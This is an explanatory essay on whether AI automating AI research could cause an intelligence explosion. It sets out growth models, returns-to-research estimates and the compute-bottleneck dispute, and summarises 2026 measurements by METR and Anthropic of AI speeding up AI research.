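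Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, an AI that had learned from a small database might improve quickly if its developers gave it the whole Library of Congress. If the first human-level AI were a computer copy of a human brain, engineers might soon find ways to simplify it and run it faster. Thorstad finds both scenarios fairly plausible, but he argues that they show only that the first improvements could come quickly. An intelligence explosion requires recalcitrance to stay low while intelligence grows many times over. Bostrom accepts that improvements to brain copies might soon run into diminishing returns.

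### The economists' model

Intelligence and recalcitrance are hard to measure. More recent work avoids some of this difficulty by using a model that economists apply to research in general. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) introduces the model with a simple example in which AI does all AI research and the number of computers stays fixed, so only the software can improve.

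In a simple example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, and the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the work triples while the number of researchers only doubles.

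In a second version of the example, each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The first doubling still takes two months. The next requires three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half, and each doubling after that takes 75% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but the doublings speed up only if the work needed for each one grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

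The general model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply a version of it to AI software. In its basic form, it is

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is now the level of software, R is the research effort going into it, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for how researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. If λ were 0.5, it would take four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of the software level halves the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve.

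With a fixed number of human researchers, progress in this model slows whenever β is greater than 0. Automation makes R proportional to A, because if software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research. Substituting A for R, and leaving out the constant, turns R^λ·A^(1−β) into A^(1+λ−β). This is Ord's equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β.

The percentage growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, so it is proportional to A^(λ−β). As software improves, this rate rises if λ is greater than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if the two are equal, which makes growth exponential. Economists usually express the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the *returns to research*, and growth accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

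The ratio is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Researchers can therefore try to estimate it from the work of human programmers, before AI takes over that work, though the estimates are uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling after automation takes one year. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. For r = 1.3 this factor is 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, so the doublings take 1 year, 0.81 years, 0.66 years and so on. This infinite series sums to 1/(1 − 2^(−0.3)), or about 5.3 years. For r = 0.7 each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last, and the series has no finite sum.

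| r | Each doubling takes | First thousandfold gain | Next thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long as the last | 30 years | 242 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 0.81 times as long as the last | 4.7 years | 7 months |

The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly it speeds up or slows down. Forethought, for example, calculates that with r = 0.7 each doubling would take 1.35 times as long as the last. It assumes that researchers never get in one another's way, so λ is 1 and β must be about 1.43. If λ were 0.7 and β were 1, r would be the same, but each doubling would take 1.23 times as long as the last.

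The condition that r be greater than 1 also depends on assumptions about what research needs. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same threshold but notes that the simple model treats thinking as the only input. If progress also requires computing-intensive experiments, the model overstates the likelihood of an explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out an extreme case in which r greater than 1 is not enough, because extra thinking substitutes so poorly for computing power that research effort has an upper limit, however many AI researchers there are.

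Ord adds that when A stands for efficiency, the model describes a growing number of equally able researchers. He calls this a "labour explosion" and says it is not really an *intelligence* explosion. He thinks the model may understate what could happen, since AI systems could also make themselves more intelligent. Davidson and Houlden try to include such gains by counting an improvement as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. But a thousandfold rise in A might then mean a thousand times as many researchers rather than a mind a thousand times as capable as ours, so the mathematics alone does not imply the kind of superintelligence Bostrom describes.

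### What happens to the infinity

Nobody expects software to become infinitely good. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule out endless doubling, although he sees little reason to think that human brains are close to the limit. Forethought points out that a fixed set of computers can run only a finite number of different programs, one of which must be the best. Davidson and Houlden add that no software will ever make a pocket calculator think like a top human expert.

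To allow for this, they put a ceiling on software and make r fall by the same amount with every doubling, until it reaches 0 at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.3, as in the earlier case, and the ceiling is 30 doublings away, or about a billion times the starting level, r falls below 1 after seven doublings. By then a doubling takes about five months, and progress then begins to slow. The fifteenth doubling takes more than a year again. At 5.3 years, when the original formula reaches infinity, software is only a little over 500 times better than at the start.

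The ceiling therefore has a large effect long before software gets near it. The size of the effect depends on how r falls, and Davidson and Houlden admit that their model of that decline could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If r stayed at 1.3 until software was just below the ceiling, nearly all of the billionfold gain would come within about 5.3 years.

Delays can also remove the infinity. Ord defines the *generation time* as the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better system that it builds. If every generation takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year, and twelve finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. Infinite growth is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Li and colleagues similarly prove that, in their own version of the model, any fixed delay before an improvement starts to help with research, however short,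 prevents the formula from reaching infinity.

Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)*, which uses a more detailed version of the economists' model, growth that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this results from the type of equation people have chosen. If the growth of A is proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm, the percentage growth rate rises forever but A is finite at every date. Starting from 2, A could reach about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. The absence of an infinity would do little to make such a process easier to control.

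Ord, like Sandberg, takes the infinity in a hyperbolic model as a sign that the model will stop applying before the date when it reaches infinity. Even a model that fits well until then may be a poor guide to timing. Li and colleagues treat improvements as separate discoveries that arrive at random, and find that this makes the date of the explosion random too. Forecasts do not become more accurate relative to the time left as the date approaches. If a forecaster's typical error is a third of the remaining time with about a year left, it is still a third with about a week left.

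### Large speed-ups without an explosion

If r is below 1, progress slows after AI takes over the research, but it may start from a very high speed. Automation could cause an initial jump in progress because the computers used to train an advanced AI system can then run a great many copies of it.

Davidson and Houlden consider an AI company that replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. Progress would speed up by much less than that, because the systems would duplicate some of one another's work and would have no more computing power for experiments than the human researchers had. In a simple version of their model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, and making them think 30 times as fast multiplies this by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Surveys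 of AI researchers suggest similar figures. To be cautious, Davidson and Houlden use a range from 2 to 32, with a middle value of 8. These numbers are based partly on guesses about a situation nobody has yet seen.

Suppose software was doubling every three months before automation, as they assume, and progress then becomes eight times as fast. The first doubling takes 11 days. If r is 0.7 and β is 1, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. Software still improves 32-fold in the first three months, instead of doubling once. It improves a thousandfold in a little over 11 months, which would have taken two and a half years at the old pace. By then, a doubling takes three months again.

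Forethought gives a more extreme example, with r = 0.9 and a first doubling that takes three days. Software doubles about 30 times in the first year, which Forethought equates to five years of progress at the 2025 rate. The next year brings only about a year and a half of progress at that rate. Forethought considers a much larger burst very unlikely when r is below 1.

A value of r above 1 does not guarantee rapid change either. If r is 1.01, β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the formula reaches infinity only after about 145 years. People would have far more time to respond to that explosion than to the burst of progress that follows an eightfold jump at r = 0.7.

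## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Nobody has yet observed AI repeatedly improving itself, so people who disagree about whether rapid growth would last base their arguments on past technological growth.

### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil offers the best-known evidence that growth speeds up. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* plotted how much computing a fixed sum of money could buy during the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators to microchips. By his figures, the amount doubled every three years early in the century and every year by the end, which is faster than exponential growth. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he also charted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with shorter and shorter gaps between them.

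The milestone charts are weaker evidence than the computing curve because their results depend on which milestones someone chooses. A chart that counts the telephone and the personal computer separately, but treats the whole spread of farming as one event, will show history speeding up. The computing curve is based on measurements, but they measure the cost of computing, which can fall without machines becoming more intelligent.

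Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled lists of milestones himself, objected to how Kurzweil fitted his curves. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that natural growth that looks exponential turns out to be S-shaped. He thought a more careful fit would have shown Kurzweil that the American economy had already stopped growing exponentially. Kurzweil answers such objections by saying that computing has followed a series of S-curves, with a new technology taking over each time one levelled off. This happened several times in the twentieth century, but that does not guarantee a successor to the microchip.

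### A hyperbola that failed

Von Foerster's population model of 1960 shows how a hyperbola can fit the past well and still fail. His formula was

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The number 2026.87 stands for 13 November 2026, when the formula divides by zero. The table compares it with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
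| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

Forty years after von Foerster published the formula, its estimate of world population was only about 13% too high, but twenty years after that it was more than three times the actual figure.

There was good reason to expect population growth to be hyperbolic. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years, population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. This loop broke when people in richer societies chose to have fewer children, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth. Nobody could have seen this change coming from two thousand years of population figures alone.

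Ord points out that even if a hyperbola fits AI progress only briefly, it might still describe a very large rise in ability. That is possible, but von Foerster's formula stayed roughly right for only one more doubling of the population, from three billion to six, while a thousandfold rise in intelligence would take ten doublings.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad gives four reasons to expect the growth of AI to slow: good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, physical limits constrain growth, and performance rises much more slowly than computing power.

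Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch are soon gone. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars that companies spent on research. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew 15% more slowly. Thorstad's main example is Moore's law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that sustaining it took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

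Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them. He concedes that AI would avoid one cause of it, the growing amount that human researchers must learn before they can contribute anything new.

The usual reply is that chip companies had to hire and train people to do eighteen times as much research, whereas AI researchers would multiply as their software improved. Progress would then slow only if r, the returns to research, were below 1.

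The Moore's law figures suggest a high r, so the eighteenfold rise in research effort is not by itself evidence against an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that when technology and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by that of the effort. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was about 5, far above the threshold of 1. This does not show that r is as high for AI software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also point out that Bloom's measure of effort includes spending on equipment, so r would be lower if only the number of researchers grew.

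### Moore's law and Bostrom's model

Bostrom's model produces an intelligence explosion because recalcitrance, the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit, is inversely proportional to intelligence. To make this plausible, he supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while people put constant effort into improving it, which he says roughly matches Moore's law combined with advances in software.

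Thorstad objects that Bostrom misreads the history of computer chips in two ways. The research effort behind chip improvements rose eighteenfold rather than staying constant, and a chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as intelligent. He concludes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, has been rising, and that with realistic figures, Bostrom's model would not even produce exponential growth.

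The rise in effort weakens the model less than it seems to. A doubling in 2014 took eighteen times as much effort as one in 1971, but it also added about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell about 165,000-fold. If progress is measured in transistors, recalcitrance fell almost as steeply as Bostrom assumed. With only this correction, his formula reaches infinity after about 23 months instead of 18.

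Thorstad's other point is much more damaging. If intelligence rises by the same amount each time the number of transistors doubles, each increase takes more effort than the last. Recalcitrance therefore rises, and growth in Bostrom's model is slower than exponential. The historical data can therefore support either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how intelligence relates to computing power.

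### Linear scores from exponential computing

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows far more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites a 2022 study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially, while performance improved only linearly.

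If this pattern holds in general, intelligence could grow exponentially only if computing power grew much faster than exponentially. But whether growth looks linear depends on the scale. In chess, a player with an Elo rating 400 points above an opponent's can expect to score about ten times as much as that opponent, and a player 800 points above can expect to score about a hundred times as much. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its expected score ratio against a fixed opponent. The objection from diminishing returns works better for weather forecasting, where progress is measured in days of accurate forecasts rather than on a logarithmic scale like Elo.

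Thorstad invites defenders of the singularity to suggest a measure of performance that rises exponentially. One candidate is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. Chan and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. But nobody has shown that a system that can do tasks twice as long is twice as intelligent, so this measure does not settle the question either.

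Cunningham and colleagues measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests and rises by roughly equal steps each time the computing power used in training doubles. They use an exponential version of the index, which makes growth look very fast, while the original index would make the same growth look slow. Their test for runaway growth gives the same answer with either version, because it depends only on how much extra research a better system gets done and how much that research improves the next system. Linear scores are therefore a reason to doubt claims that intelligence has been doubling, but they do not show that self-improvement would fizzle out.

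### Slow steps and physical limits

A *bottleneck* is a step that cannot be sped up and so limits the whole process. If AI makes 90 days of a 100-day project instant but cannot speed up the rest, the project still takes 10 days, so it is only ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes. To make it a thousand times as fast, AI would have to eliminate 99.9% of the work.

Thorstad expects many such steps, including mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. He also thinks the physical limits on hardware are close. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are strong objections to an intelligence explosion that depends on better hardware, but they matter less if AI improves only its software and runs on existing computers.

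Software development also has slow steps. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so if every improvement needed a new training run, there could be only about four rounds of improvement a year. Developers can partly avoid this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues do not think anyone knows how much these methods can help.

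AI may also improve some parts of its software much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that runs two processes, only one of which AI can make more efficient. The total computation needed falls quickly at first. Once the improved process needs almost none, nearly all the remaining computation goes to the other one, and progress stalls. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", which could look like the start of an explosion and then end.

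Software has nevertheless had a lot of room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 in seven years, or between nine and ten doublings of efficiency. This does not show how many more doublings are possible, and a small, old model may have less room for improvement than the most advanced ones.

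### Estimates of the returns to software research

The most direct evidence about diminishing returns in AI comes from attempts to measure r for AI software. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with existing estimates of how fast software had improved.

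The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% range for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above 1. The other two ranges include values below 1, and the wider one runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research, r stayed as high as the central estimates, and nothing else held up the work, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

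This calculation uses an average value of 1.4 for λ, the exponent for research effort. With λ above 1, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such a value unrealistic, though they hope their estimate of r is still reasonable. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17. Whether r is above 1 therefore matters more than the value of λ.

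Ho and Whitfill give several reasons for doubt. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, nearly all language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network and came largely from work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate had been constant.

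They also tried a second method that avoids counting papers. They estimated how fast OpenAI's staff and computing power had grown since late 2022, weighted the two by how much the company spends on each, and compared the result with the rate of software progress. This gave an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. The method ignores outside research that OpenAI also relies on. Research effort in universities has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate.

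In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a similar estimate, putting r at about 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent improving them had both roughly tripled each year. They describe their calculation as very rough, and most of the data are from before AI began to do much of the research.

All these estimates may be too high, because they come from years in which developers also used far more computing power to train their models. Some algorithms help mainly when models are large. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimated that algorithms for the main phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If better algorithms are useful only with more and more computing power, software cannot keep improving for long on a fixed set of computers. But developers may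 have found these algorithms because they knew they would soon have more computing power and looked for ways to use it. With fixed hardware, they might have looked for different algorithms and found them.

The estimates could also be too low. Most cover only the main phase of training and leave out later improvements, such as teaching a model to use tools. They also treat a better AI system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

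The available estimates therefore fall close to the threshold, some above and some below. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown growth would keep accelerating, but the measurements do not show that diminishing returns would prevent it.

### The dispute over computing power

Researchers need computing power (*compute*) to test their ideas, and in a software-only explosion they would have to share a fixed amount of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, one of the most recent models, leaves this problem out.

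Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending goes on compute and one third on staff. In a common economic model, this means that increasing only the number of researchers has a third of the effect of increasing both. All their estimates of r would then have to be divided by three, and even the highest would fall from 1.9 to about 0.6.

That model assumes that researchers can partly make up for a lack of compute, for instance by designing better experiments. This assumption could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. In economics, the *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, adding researchers can keep speeding up progress without more compute, but if it is below 1, the lack of compute eventually caps the pace.

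Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek had divided their spending between researchers and compute between 2014 and 2024, as wages rose and compute became cheaper. They obtained two opposite results:

- When they counted all compute equally, the elasticity was about 2.6. Researchers could easily replace compute, so an explosion would be possible.
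- When they counted how many experiments close to the size of the largest models a company could afford, the elasticity was about −0.1. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

The results differ because compute became cheaper while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment of similar size became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu also had only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year, and estimated some wages from sources such as job advertisements. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and about 10% to final training runs.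 Using the wrong fraction would affect the results only if the true fraction changed over the decade, but a large change could make the second result in particular badly wrong.

In reply to the bottleneck argument, Forethought argues that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of computers could run more and more experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this would not help if useful experiments had to be nearly as large as the biggest training run. Better algorithms also make training the largest models more efficient, so developers can use the same computers to build more capable ones. Experiments close to that scale would therefore need as much compute as before, and a company could still run only the same number of them.

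The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and that AI might find better ways to do so. But small experiments may provide little evidence about some of the most important ideas. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that more data are needed to settle the question.

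Even if compute limits progress, the limit might be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) applies a standard economic formula with an elasticity a little above 0.8. At that value, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That rules out infinite growth, but a year's progress would take only 12 days. The limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. If compute and researchers are equally important at the start, progress could at most double in speed with an elasticity of 0.5.

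Some people doubt that the limits are so low. They imagine a company with as much compute as OpenAI, but whose researchers are less able and think ten times as slowly. It would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if faster and better researchers stopped being useful at just the level humans have reached. Defenders of the bottleneck can answer that the slow company would leave many of its computers idle, whereas researchers at real companies already complain that they have too little compute. This suggests that real companies are closer to the limit than the imaginary one, but it does not show how close they are.

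Data could be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues expect that from 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel describes a study he commissioned that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the main phase of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways of filtering existing text and generating artificial text, work that AI could take over from human researchers, so the finding does not clearly support the sceptics. These methods are less likely to help in fields such as biology, where an AI cannot reason its way to unrecorded facts and new data often come from slow and expensive experiments.

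Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these considerations to estimate how close AI progress is to accelerating without more people or more compute. With r at about 1, they calculate that this would happen if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. The company's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, so the true gain may be lower. But they think the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out that it will soon pass 15%.

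## How much AI is speeding up AI research

The estimates of r come mostly from years in which people did nearly all the research. During 2026, AI took over much of the work at leading companies, and evaluators began to measure the effect. People who discuss the results often conflate three claims: that AI helps researchers, that AI progress has accelerated, and that the acceleration sustains itself. AI could make researchers twice as fast without speeding up progress, if ideas also became twice as hard to find. Progress could also double in speed once and then stay at that speed. An intelligence explosion requires the acceleration to sustain itself, so that progress keeps getting faster without more people or compute.

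### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on an AI news site, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check part of the conclusion.

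The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers the uncertainty in only one way of analysing the data, and other reasonable choices gave METR results from 1.1 to 2.9. After also considering the redacted evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

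When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the company's acceleration look larger than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would not count against the figure of 1.9. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports two more reasons METR gave that the 1.9 figure might be too high. Anthropic's models may have become fitted too closely to the tests, and the company's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, the newest models are approaching the maximum score on many tests, which could hide some of their progress.

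The result also depends on which models METR counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7 and that newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. Including the unreleased models makes it harder to believe that progress jumped once, with the release of a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone could still argue this from the models on sale alone. Even with the unreleased models, the change from 1.7 to 1.9 does not show that the pace is still rising, because 1.7 is well inside METR's interval.

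METR is confident that Anthropic did not get this acceleration by increasing its training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If that means 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

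All these figures are for tasks with clear goals and checkable results. Epoch AI found a similar pattern across the industry. Progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error. Epoch found no speedup on another test, WeirdML V2, but it had too little early data to reliably detect one.

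Two weeks after the assessment, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new tests of public models on skills that AI research requires. The tests added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's usual ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that called for judgement. METR also asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the resulting tests useful. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so this is direct evidence that people still have to do some of the work.

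In its assessment of Anthropic, METR similarly found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. The acceleration METR measured therefore comes from people and AI working together. This measurement is good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up on the tasks the index covers, but the size of the increase is much less certain than the figure of 1.9 suggests.

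### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of its models, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research, rather than more compute or other resources, caused the acceleration.

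Anthropic's judgement of how close AI was to automating research changed quickly during 2026. In its February risk report, the company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In a May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because the survey had too few respondents and answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

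By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its new risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

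METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review describes the threshold as an early warning, which means a company can cross it before its models are dangerous.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from its findings that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it counts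 an expected doubling the same as an observed one. But since the announcement was partly a forecast, it does not independently confirm METR's measurement.

### Why more code does not mean as much more research

Estimates of how much AI helps researchers can differ tenfold depending on the method. The simplest method is to ask the researchers. When METR visited Anthropic, some staff estimated in informal polls that AI made them as much as 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight because the staff had not thought about them for long.

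METR had reason to be cautious because of a trial it ran in early 2025 with experienced open-source programmers. It randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took about 20% longer when they used it. The models in the trial are now too old for the slowdown to describe AI's effect today, but the trial still shows that experts can misjudge whether AI is helping them, as well as how much.

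METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer models, but reported in February 2026 that many developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their tasks without AI. The people who benefit most from AI are probably the most reluctant to give it up, so the trial would tend to underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who had several AI agents working at once. From talking to participants, METR thought AI probably helped more than it had a year earlier. It also concluded in a progress report that recent models speed developers up, but it regarded the new data as only very weak evidence of how much.

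Even an accurate measure of speed can exaggerate the benefit of AI. Suppose AI lets a researcher draw a chart in one minute instead of an hour, and she now draws ten charts a day that she wouldn't have bothered with before. She draws each one 60 times as fast, but most may be worth little. For a survey published in May 2026, METR therefore asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced. It called such surveys "flawed but useful", noting that people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities.

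Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added eight times as much code to its software per day as from 2021 to 2024. That does not mean they did eight times as much research, because researchers also choose experiments, wait for them to finish, and interpret the results.

A common economic formula gives a rough estimate of how much producing more code increases research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and their output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work. If AI increases the amount of code eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

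This formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1. Other values barely change the answer, provided researchers divide their time to get the most research done. Let x be the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and let U be the factor by which research output rises as a result. If the elasticity is 2, the general version of the formula gives U = (x + 1)/2, and the amount of code rises by a factor of x²/U. Setting x²/U equal to 8 gives x ≈ 4.8 and U ≈ 2.9. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

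| Elasticity | Speed-up of coding | Time now spent coding | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster will shift their time to other work, so they would write eight times as much code only if AI had sped up coding enormously. If extra code is a good substitute, they will spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up would produce the same increase. These two effects nearly cancel out.

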